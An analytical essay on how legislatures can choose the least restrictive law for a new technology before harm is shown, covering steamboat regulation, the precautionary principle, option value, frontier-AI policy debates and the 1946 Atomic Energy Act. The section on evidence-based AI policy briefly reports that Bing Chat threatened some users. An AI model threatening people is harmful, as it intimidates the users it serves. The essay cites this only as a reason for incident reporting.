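# Choosing the Least Restrictive Law for a Powerful New Technology Before Harm Is Shown

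## The choice a legislature faces before a harm has been shown

Pre-emptive governance is the legal control of a technology before the harm it aims at has occurred. A legislature that governs this way forbids, limits or supervises an activity because of what it expects, without yet having an accident to point to. The US Congress did so for atomic energy in 1946, and several bills before Congress in 2026 would do so for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. (American lawyers also speak of "preemption" when a federal statute displaces state statutes. That is a different subject, and "federal override of state law" is a clearer name for it.)

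Acting early can go wrong in two ways. If the fear proves mistaken, people lose some freedom for nothing. If the fear is sound but the law comes too late or does too little, they lose that freedom for nothing and suffer the harm too. It therefore matters a good deal which legal tool the legislature chooses, such as a duty to publish test results, a licence required before work begins, or a ban.

### Accidents first, law afterwards

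Most safety laws were passed only after the harm had been shown. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* travelled along the Hudson in 1807, and three decades of boiler explosions, fires and collisions followed before Congress tried to regulate steamboats. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up off Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed a Steamboat Act that year. It required owners to have their boats inspected, but it did not define a safe boiler, it left local judges to choose the inspectors, and it required only "suitable" lifeboats.

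In July 1852, at least seventy people died in the wreck of the steamboat *Henry Clay*, which had been racing a rival boat while carrying about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a far more detailed statute that required pressure tests for boilers, listed permitted boiler materials, and required licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained local and inconsistent. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler that broke the 1852 rules, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

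Food regulation followed the same course. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants. The meat law put federal inspectors inside the plants. Under the food and drug law, officials could usually act only after a dangerous product was on the market, and they then had to prove the danger.

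Reactive regulation of this kind has the advantage that nobody has to guess. By 1852 Congress knew how boilers failed and how the 1838 Act had failed, and it could fix both. But people died in each round, and the method assumes there will be another chance to correct the law. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, raises the same concern about pollution in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. They mostly caught up, but Parson counts that as success only if nature can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly.

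Control in advance has also produced embarrassing laws. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead. The Act was partly a response to harm, since members of Parliament had heard of fatal accidents with steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons. But the light motor car, which arrived two decades later, fell under the same rules, so for cars the Act was unintended control in advance. Parliament did not drop the flag and raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Commentators have blamed the Act for the loss of Britain's early lead in car making, which is plausible but hard to test, because France, Germany and the United States differed from Britain in more than their traffic law.

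Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats such episodes as normal. He argues that new inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, which has tended to protect established firms and suppress experiment. His examples, which include novels, comic books, elevators and video games, show that fear can lead legislatures to pass bad laws. They do not show how often this happens, because a list of fears that look foolish today leaves out the ones that were justified.

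### Too early to know, too late to control

The standard account of this difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

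More research cannot fully remove early ignorance about a technology, because many of its effects depend on which products firms make from it, how many people buy them and how those people rearrange their lives around them, and none of that has happened yet. Once it has happened, the technology is harder to change, because there are investors, workers and customers who want it to stay as it is. Early design choices can also be hard to reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the internet, whose early designers optimised for computers working in isolation rather than as parts of a network. The resulting risks proved hard to remove after evidence of them had emerged, because the architecture still reflected those choices.

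Societies do control some technologies well, so the dilemma cannot always hold. Parson more usefully treats knowledge and control separately and asks how much of each a society has in a given case. An engine may be new while the pollutants in its exhaust are well known, so regulators know early what to look for. Societies know less about how civil aviation and nuclear power might fail, because the worst failures are rare and have complex causes. But control over both is strong, because competent organisations run a limited number of standardised facilities and hardly anyone opposes strict safety as such. Engineers could therefore build in many layers of protection without knowing everything that might go wrong.

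Cases are hard when both are weak, and Parson includes artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering among them. Each name covers a range of loosely related capabilities whose dangers depend heavily on what users decide to do, so a rule that defines its scope by the name may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies he proposed. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they did not depend on any one, to prefer decisions they could correct easily, and to manage entrenchment as it developed. The advice applies to statutes as well as machines, since people also come to profit from a statute. The red flag requirement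 stayed in force for years after there was any good reason for it.

Legislatures also face the pacing problem, in which legal institutions move more slowly than the technology they are supposed to govern. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this problem structural. Dickinson attributes it in American agencies to the demands of rulemaking, since officials must complete cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessment and executive review, and must draft with the inevitable lawsuit in mind. The gap is wide for AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI policy, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that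 AI development would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years.

One respondent in that survey objected that the argument that law lags behind technology is old and "not universally true". The steamboat case partly supports this objection. Congress took thirty-three days to act in 1852, but it acted only after a wreck.

Dickinson draws a different lesson from the slowness of lawmaking. If rules written for one technology are out of date before they take effect, he argues, legislatures should mostly rely on general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and compensation for injury, which is already in force and applies to any technology. This is persuasive for a swindle that uses a faked video, because existing fraud law covers it. It is less persuasive where the feared harm is so large that no defendant could pay for it, because people can claim compensation only after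 an injury has happened.

### Lead time, deadline and restrictiveness

The choice of instrument depends on the deadline and the lead time. The deadline is the date by which the instrument must work to prevent the harm. The lead time is the period from the decision to legislate until the instrument changes behaviour. It extends well past the vote, because an agency may have to write detailed rules and hire inspectors, and companies have to change what they do. For fourteen years after Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1838, each inspector applied their own standard of what was safe.

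If the deadline is *D* and an instrument has a lead time of *L*, the legislature must decide by *D* − *L*. For a harm expected in January 2030, an instrument that takes three years to work requires a decision by January 2027, while one that takes six months allows the legislature to wait until July 2029. The pacing problem therefore worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because a slower instrument requires the legislature to decide earlier, when it knows less. In practice, both *D* and *L* are estimates, and often poor ones.

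An instrument's restrictiveness is how far it limits people's freedom. This depends on how many people it binds, how much it forbids them to do, how long it binds them, and who must prove what.

The number of people a law binds can grow long after it passes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 against hackers who broke into government systems. In 1996 it extended the Act to practically any machine connected to the internet, and such machines then became common at work and in people's pockets. Under one reading, an employee who checked private email at work against company policy violated the Act. As Dickinson recounts, the Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, by six votes to three.

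A law that permits a technology under severe conditions can restrict it more than a narrow ban would. The Locomotive Act allowed motor cars, but only at walking pace behind a pedestrian with a red flag, which for most purposes amounted to a ban. How long a law lasts also matters. Drivers could have put up with the red flag for two years while Parliament studied the new machines, but the Act had no end date and the rule lasted thirty-one years.

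The burden of proof is the easiest dimension to overlook. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the government had to show that an added ingredient might injure health before it could have the food condemned. Under modern American drug law, a drug's maker must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it. The two rules may lead to the same result when evidence is plentiful, but when it is missing, the product stays on sale under the first rule and off the market under the second. Legislatures that act before any harm has occurred nearly always have little evidence, so who bears the burden may affect the outcome more than the rest of the statute.

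It also shapes how officials behave. Dickinson notes that the public blames the FDA for approving a harmful drug, while the patients who suffer because a good drug came late are largely invisible. If this makes regulators lean towards caution, requiring developers to prove safety will restrict more in practice than the law's wording suggests.

These dimensions do not add up to a single score. An instrument is clearly less restrictive than another if it is lighter on some dimensions and heavier on none. A six-month ban on three companies is harder to rank against a permanent reporting duty on ten thousand, and the legislature has to decide which kind of burden it considers worse.

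### The principle, and an invented case

Under the principle examined here, a legislature chooses the least restrictive of the instruments that would work by the deadline. It first discards any that would fail or come too late, and only then compares the burdens of those that remain.

Suppose a company breeds a soil bacterium that protects wheat from blight. In laboratory trials it also kills earthworms. No farmer has used it yet, so it has harmed no fields, but it multiplies in soil and nobody knows how to remove it. The company will sell it for the spring sowing eighteen months from now. The legislature has four instruments to consider.

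| Instrument | Lead time | Would it work by month 18? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to publish the trial results | 3 months | No: farmers with blighted wheat would buy it anyway | Very little |
| A standard that allows only strains unable to multiply | 30 months, since an agency must first devise the test | No: a year too late | The sale of strains that multiply |
| A ban on outdoor use until the standard is in force | 6 months | Yes | Outdoor use, for about two years |
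| A permanent ban on making or keeping the bacterium | 6 months | Yes | All use and all research, for good |

Under the principle, the legislature would choose the temporary ban on outdoor use. If it considered only freedom, it would choose the duty to publish, or perhaps the standard, which is sensible but would take effect too late, a year after the bacterium was in the ground. If it considered only safety, it might choose the permanent ban, which would save the earthworms but also close the laboratories where someone might breed a harmless strain. The temporary ban protects the fields just as well and just as soon, while allowing that laboratory work to continue.

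The answer depends on the dates as much as on the danger, so it can change even when the bacterium is equally dangerous. If the company could not sell before month 36, the standard would be ready in time and even a temporary ban on all outdoor use would be excessive. If officials needed twenty months to organise the policing of every farm but could shut the company's single factory in six, the permanent ban, though heavy, would be the least restrictive option on the list that works.

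## Giving a reason to act before there is proof of harm

The legislature in the wheat example had already decided to do something about the bacterium, but its only evidence was a set of laboratory trials. A farmer losing wheat to blight could fairly ask why the government should keep the remedy off the market. To answer, the legislature needs a reason that holds without proof of harm. Four such reasons come up often, and they support very different laws.

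### Four arguments for acting early

Nobody can bring back an extinct species, and nobody in the example knows how to remove the bacterium from the soil. Proof of such harms may arrive only when the harm does, whereas the legislature can repeal an unnecessary restriction. So it seems that the legislature should restrict first and study afterwards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) calls this attitude "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn", in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*.

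Sunstein objects that restrictions cause irreversible losses too. A country that burns less coal to slow climate change may turn to nuclear power, which carries permanent dangers. But Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, argue that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if lighter regulation had made nuclear power cheap. A permanent loss can also be minor, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. A legislature that justifies a law by pointing to irreversible harm therefore has to show that the feared loss is large and clearly worse than the permanent losses the law itself would cause.

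Some scholars try to avoid the comparison by treating human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of advanced AI may also be infinite, because it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that if democracies stopped AI research, authoritarian states would probably carry on. Their reply defeats the argument from infinite loss, because a legislature can't choose between acting and waiting when all it knows is that either could lead to catastrophe. A legislature can still have a reason to act if it can describe how the catastrophe it fears would come about and has better evidence for it than for the catastrophe its law might cause.

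A different argument for acting early is that nobody knows what the technology will do. Winter and Bullock reason that AI may within ten years change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that its future abilities are unknown, and that governments will have to oversee any technology with such large military uses. But people who do not know what a technology will do also do not know which rules would help, so their ignorance is a good reason for a duty to report but a poor reason for a ban. In 1992, for example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock accept that it is hard to know which rules would help, and conclude only that governments should prepare to regulate while avoiding heavy rules for now.

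The Collingridge dilemma is another reason not to wait for proof, since control becomes harder later. The history of printing shows that this argument can serve a bad cause. As Dickinson recounts, the English Crown at first punished authors and printers after publication. But presses printed so many copies that a seditious pamphlet had usually spread by the time officials found it, so the Crown began to require permission before anything was printed. Its reasoning about timing was sound, but it wanted to prevent criticism of the monarch. A legislature can use the growing difficulty of control to decide when to act, but it needs a separate reason to believe that there is something worth preventing.

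The remaining argument is that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. Winter and Bullock warn that if it begins only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response, and an unprepared government may regulate harshly or incompetently. This argument does not depend on the harm being likely. Preparing early also gives the legislature more time to decide on severe measures, because a licensing system can start sooner if the inspectors and tests already exist.

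There is a real risk that an agency with staff and powers will look for ways to use them. The legislature can reduce this risk by funding research and testing while keeping for itself the power to forbid anything. Until it uses that power, taxpayers bear most of the cost.

### The precautionary principle in weak and strong forms

In treaties and statutes, arguments for acting before there is proof of harm usually take the form of the precautionary principle. The principle has many definitions, and disputes about it often arise because people have different ones in mind.

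The weak version of the precautionary principle removes one argument for waiting. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration leaves open which measure a government should choose, and whether it should choose any. Because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, it gives no support to a measure that costs far more than another that would do the same job.

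The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to do something that might be dangerous. They must show that it is safe, and the government must regulate even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) rejects this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because it is "literally paralyzing". Regulation can be dangerous too, so if the principle applies to every risk, it rules out regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. In the wheat example, selling the bacterium might ruin the soil and banning it might leave a region short of bread, so neither the company nor the legislature can prove that its plan is safe.

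People who use the strong version rarely notice this because they apply it to only one danger. If they consider only earthworms, they conclude that the bacterium should be banned, and if they consider only hunger, they conclude that it should be sold.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, and he gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a truly catastrophic outcome is. Second, politicians may delay without good reason, because the burdens of precaution come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. Third, sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the outcome, which economists call uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the probabilities are known.

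*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators buy an "option" against irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, meaning that they accept some cost now to be able to prevent the harm later. This is more modest than guarding against the worst case regardless of cost, and an economist can calculate when the option is worth buying.

### Steel's two conditions

Critics pose a dilemma for the precautionary principle. They say its weak version is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and its strong version contradicts itself. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel tries to find a version that avoids both objections.

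Some earlier attempts avoided only one of these problems. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed guarding against the worst case only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is certain to avert catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. His rule is coherent, but almost any sensible rule gives the same answer when a precaution is certain to work and requires little sacrifice. Legislatures seldom face such choices.

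In Steel's account, a precautionary rule specifies a harm, a level of knowledge about that harm, and a precaution, all of which can vary with the case. One such rule is that if an activity might cause irreversible harm, the government should ban it. Another is that if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause irreversible harm, people should switch to an alternative where that is feasible. Whichever rule a government adopts must satisfy two conditions, consistency and efficiency, which together define what Steel means by proportionality, the idea that the response should fit the threat.

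Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Suppose the legislature bans the bacterium because it might do irreversible harm. The ban might also do irreversible harm, since blight could wipe out a local variety of wheat, so the same rule counts against the ban. The result changes if the rule requires some scientific evidence of harm. The laboratory trials provide evidence about earthworms, so the ban is consistent if nobody has comparable evidence that two more years of blight would destroy the wheat variety. The legislature cannot meet this condition by demanding little evidence of danger from the bacterium and a great deal of evidence of harm from the ban.

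Steel's example is climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. He cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would lower world output by between 1 and 3.5 percent by 2050. That is a large cost, but he doesn't consider it a catastrophe, so a rule against catastrophes can justify the tax without also ruling it out. In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Steel is equally vague about "irreversible", which he seems to apply to any damage that takes a long time to repair. A statute that used these words would need to define them, for instance by a number of deaths or a recovery time.

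Efficiency means that the government should prefer less costly precautions among those that pass the consistency test. If lost freedom counts as a cost, and the legislature compares only instruments that would work by the deadline, efficiency amounts to the principle of the least restrictive instrument. Steel also insists that a government should not compare costs in a way that makes scientific uncertainty a reason for endless delay.

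The two principles can still lead to different laws, because "less costly" might refer to money. Closing the bacterium company's only factory would cost less than sending inspectors to every greenhouse trial, but inspections would let the research go on. A legislature that considered only money would close the factory, while one that cared about freedom would pay for the inspectors if they could do the job in time.

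Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same danger two or three times. Steel would let scientists consider how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether the evidence of harm is sufficient. Regulators, whom the government had already told to favour precaution, would then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report. As a result, a modest suspicion might look like a strong case. One remedy is to let scientists report their best estimate with its margin of error, and to add precaution only once, in the statute, where voters can see how much there is.

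### What waiting is worth

The economic argument for buying an option goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's summary, they imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If the officials preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but logging it is irreversible. If they expect better information, they should therefore be willing to give up something to keep the choice open.

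The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose using it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has a hidden defect. If it does, any use at all causes an irreversible loss of 500. Suppose also that scientists will know by the end of the first period whether the defect exists, even if nobody uses the technology before then.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
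|---|---|---|
| Allow use at once | 10 + 10 − (5% × 500) | −5 |
| Ban use permanently | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Ban use for one period, then allow it only if there is no defect | 0 + (95% × 10) | 9.5 |

A legislature that considered only the first two choices would impose the permanent ban and give up a technology that is 95 percent likely to be harmless. The temporary ban is just as certain to avoid the loss, and it keeps most of the second period's benefit. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from being able to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice, so here it is 9.5 − 0 = 9.5.

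Waiting can also be right when allowing the technology immediately would be better than banning it permanently. If the possible loss is 300 instead of 500, immediate use is worth 5, which is better than a permanent ban, but waiting is still worth 9.5. Immediate use and waiting are worth the same when the possible loss is 210, because 20 − (5% × 210) = 9.5. Below 210, the legislature should allow immediate use. Between 210 and 400, immediate use is better than a permanent ban but worse than a temporary one.

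The legislature also doesn't need to know the exact probability of a defect. With a possible loss of 500, waiting is better than immediate use as long as the chance of a defect is above about 2 percent. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 3 percent or 8 percent could therefore both support a temporary ban.

They would also have to agree that waiting will teach them something. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not development goes ahead. But sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it. A legislature that banned use would then know no more at the end of the first period than at the start. Allowing use at that point would be worth 10 − 25, or −15, so it would refuse again, and the temporary ban would become a permanent one worth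 0. With a possible loss of 300, waiting would be worse than allowing use at once, which was worth 5. A temporary ban would no longer be the best choice for possible losses between 210 and 400.

A small trial may solve this problem. Suppose the legislature allows 1 percent of normal use in the first period, that this is enough to reveal any defect, and that the damage is also 1 percent of the full loss. The trial brings a benefit of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.25, and makes possible the 9.5 in the second period, for a total of 9.35. That is nearly as good as learning without any use. But if the harm spreads by itself, as it would with a bacterium that multiplies in soil, even a small trial could cause the full loss of 500. The trial would then be worth about −15, which is far worse than a permanent ban.

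More realistically, research would find the defect only some of the time. If it never raises a false alarm, it has to catch at least 61 percent of real defects for the temporary ban in the table to be worth more than a permanent one. Below that, the technology would still be too dangerous to allow after a clean result. A moratorium therefore needs a research programme with a fair chance of detecting a defect if there is one, because without such a programme it would probably amount to a permanent ban.

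The benefit lost by waiting can also change the answer. If the technology is a medicine and an epidemic raises the first period's benefit from 10 to 40, immediate use is worth 25 and waiting is still worth 9.5. Patients' deaths during the moratorium are also irreversible.

There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that the option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Legislatures may also learn more from a better estimate of the harm than from refining the theory of when to wait.

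### The case against early law

All of this assumes that a legislature can list the possible outcomes and that its law will work as intended, and Dickinson doubts both. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that no legislature or agency can gather the knowledge it would need, because that knowledge is scattered among many people and constantly changes. Lawmakers who act early must guess how fast a technology will develop and in what direction, and they write rules before anyone has settled which questions the rules should address.

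This is a strong argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against acting at all, because leaving a technology alone also relies on a forecast that nothing irreversible will happen before lawmakers act. Someone who thinks forecasts are worthless has no more reason to expect safety than danger.

Dickinson's next argument is about capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation. A few large companies gain a great deal from a rule that suits them, while the burden on everyone else is spread so thinly that hardly anyone fights it. Large companies can also afford to comply with rules that drive out their smaller competitors. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify that their users were adults, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. A legislature that judged the law's restrictiveness by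 its effect on Facebook would have missed its effect on these smaller networks.

Much of the general law that Dickinson prefers to early statutes is common law, which judges develop case by case. Judges rule on actual facts with an actual victim, and their mistakes bind fewer people than mistakes in a statute. Dickinson thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general". Courts can correct the law in the next case after a fraud or a defective product, but a correction may come too late after an irreversible catastrophe.

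Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation" overlaps with Dickinson's. In a 2014 book of that name, which Dickinson cites, Thierer warned that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases would destroy the "freedom to experiment". As Winter and Bullock describe Thierer's approach to AI, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry develop voluntary standards, but do little more. Developers would not need permission, and anyone who wanted to stop them would bear the burden of proof.

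Winter and Bullock think permissionless innovation is usually sound. But they object that people who find it obviously right for AI tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will never become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons and regulate only after one went off. Permissionless innovation therefore suits technologies whose failures are small enough for society to survive and learn from. The disagreement about AI is largely over whether it is such a technology, and a general preference for freedom does not settle that.

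### When asking for proof becomes a way to delay

A middle position between prohibition and permission is to regulate only on good evidence. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made the case more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, writing that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence.

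*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding evidence can keep it from appearing, because the companies that the law would regulate hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Good results can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

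Casper and colleagues also show that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 a physicist made a similar argument against action on climate change. They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties.

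The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not prove that any particular demand for evidence is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because the doctor was resisting existing evidence, while Newsom and Lofgren were asking for evidence about disasters that had not happened. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

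The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation limits how they do it or makes them disclose something, as a nutrition label does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and accident reports would produce the missing evidence. If the government sets the registration threshold badly, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms, which is a minor burden.

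On this reading, the two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence before highly committal policies, and a duty to report accidents involves little commitment. Opponents of such a duty fear that reports will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded elected officials, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

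Their proposal fits the reasoning for waiting, since it imposes a small burden to learn something before a larger decision. But it does not prevent the harm. If an irreversible harm could occur before the reports arrive, a legislature that chooses only process rules risks letting it happen. Some information may also be unavailable before release. Casper and colleagues note that researchers can hardly predict most of AI's effects on society in a laboratory, so useful reports on those effects may have to come from people already using the technology.

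### A duty to act under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are required, not merely permitted, to act before there is proof of harm. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so it binds states beyond the environmental treaties where it developed. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires a state to protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that if AI might cause human extinction, states have a duty to regulate its development even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

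The argument is weakest where it moves from the treaties to a general principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle legally requires, and a government that rejected the duty could point to that debate. They also accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. They cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which more than a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows serious concern among people who know the field, but it doesn't show how such a catastrophe would happen or which law would stop it.

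A government that accepted the duty would still have to choose a measure. It might require companies to report dangerous test results, require licenses for the largest models, or forbid some research altogether, and it could defend any of these as protecting life. If it relied on the wording of the Rio Declaration, it would also have to defend its choice as cost-effective. A ban would be hard to defend that way if a less restrictive measure would work as well and as soon.

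## A drastic law made in advance: the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In 1946 atomic energy had almost no peaceful uses, and nobody had yet built an atomic power station. The US Congress nevertheless put some of the heaviest controls in its history on the technology. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the federal government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly every plant that could make them. A court could sentence someone to death for disclosing atomic secrets in order to injure the United States.

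### How Congress justified a monopoly

President Harry Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy on October 3, 1945, about eight weeks after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He conceded that his proposals "may seem drastic and far reaching" but argued that atomic energy was too dangerous to be governed by ordinary legal ideas (Truman Library, 1945). He also had a practical reason to hurry. The government had built vast plants in Washington State and Tennessee under its wartime powers, and many of the people who ran them were preparing to leave because they did not know what would become of the work. Even so, he wanted the proposed Atomic Energy Commission to interfere as little as possible with private research and enterprise.

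Truman was more specific in a February 1946 letter to Senator Brien McMahon, who had introduced the bill that became the Act (Truman Library, 1946). He thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or make fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that could be used to build a bomb. But he applied that reasoning only to the material and its production. He wanted private firms to be able to develop devices that used atomic energy, and he asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research".

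In section 1 of the Act, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" but wrote that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined", and concluded that it would have to revise the law from time to time. Congress justified the monopoly by defence, which it placed above every other aim, and did not argue that civilian uses were dangerous because they were unknown. The monopoly covered civilian energy because the material that could run a power station could also be used in a bomb that could destroy a city.

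Congress could therefore have given a farmer or an industrialist who objected to the law a better answer than "we don't know what this will do". It could name the harm, the material that would cause it and the people it wanted to keep away from that material. Congress still had a lot to learn. McMahon's *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), a 125-page document that his committee gave senators, had an appendix that included an introductory article by the physicist E. U. Condon and a reading list.

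*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, attributes the wide acceptance of the government monopoly to anxiety about the Soviet Union and to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had long fought big government, championed the monopoly. Their support may reflect the strength of the argument for it, or only how frightened people were in 1946.

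### A different control for each activity

James Newman worked on the Act as counsel to McMahon's committee. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, he and Miller describe it as an attempt to give each activity "a control no more drastic than its character requires", which is close to the principle of the least restrictive instrument. Newman was not a neutral judge of the Act, but its text largely supports this description.

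| Activity | Control | Where the control stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Owning fissionable material | Government only | Researchers could hold government-owned material in amounts too small for a bomb |
| Owning a plant that makes it | Government only | Private research facilities too slow to supply a bomb "within a reasonable period of time" |
| Buying, selling or exporting uranium and thorium | Licence | Ore still in the ground, and quantities the Commission thought unimportant |
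| Using atomic energy in industry | Licence, after a report to Congress | Research and medical treatment |
| Making atomic weapons | Only the Commission or those it authorised, with the President's consent at least once a year | Research on weapons |

Congress based several of these limits on how much material a bomb requires. A university could own equipment that made traces of plutonium if the Commission believed the equipment could not produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The government owned even the traces, but it had to pay for them and could let the university keep them in its laboratory.

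A monopoly on an essential material can easily become a ban on research. To prevent this, Congress directed the Commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", as far as practicable. The Commission could first set aside what it needed for itself, which weakened this duty, particularly while uranium was scarce. But a scientist's request for a small amount still fell within what Congress had told the Commission to supply.

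Congress took similar care over minor matters. The Commission could demand reports from people who handled uranium, but not where reporting would discourage prospectors from looking for new deposits. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons. If an invention had other uses, the owner lost only part of the patent. In Newman and Miller's example, the inventor of a high-vacuum pump that worked in both uranium plants and ordinary industry lost patent rights only over its use in the uranium plants.

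One of these exceptions backfired. Congress exempted medical devices from licences to leave doctors free. But only licence holders had the right to use important atomic patents at a reasonable royalty, so people who needed no licence did not get that right. As a result, Newman and Miller point out, the inventor of an atomic treatment for cancer could charge whatever patients would pay, while the inventor of an atomic battery was limited to a reasonable royalty.

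### Secrecy and punishment

Congress drew the rules on information much more broadly. It created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed restricted, no matter who had discovered it, unless the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. An engineer's calculations for a power station therefore fell into the same category as the design of a bomb. The government relied on this category in 1979 when it sued in *United States v. Progressive* to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

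The benefit of this secrecy was uncertain from the start. In October 1945, Truman had told Congress that scientists almost unanimously believed the essential theory was already widely known and foreign researchers could catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Secrecy may have delayed that test, since running a plutonium plant takes more than theory, but it did not keep the bomb from a determined government for long.

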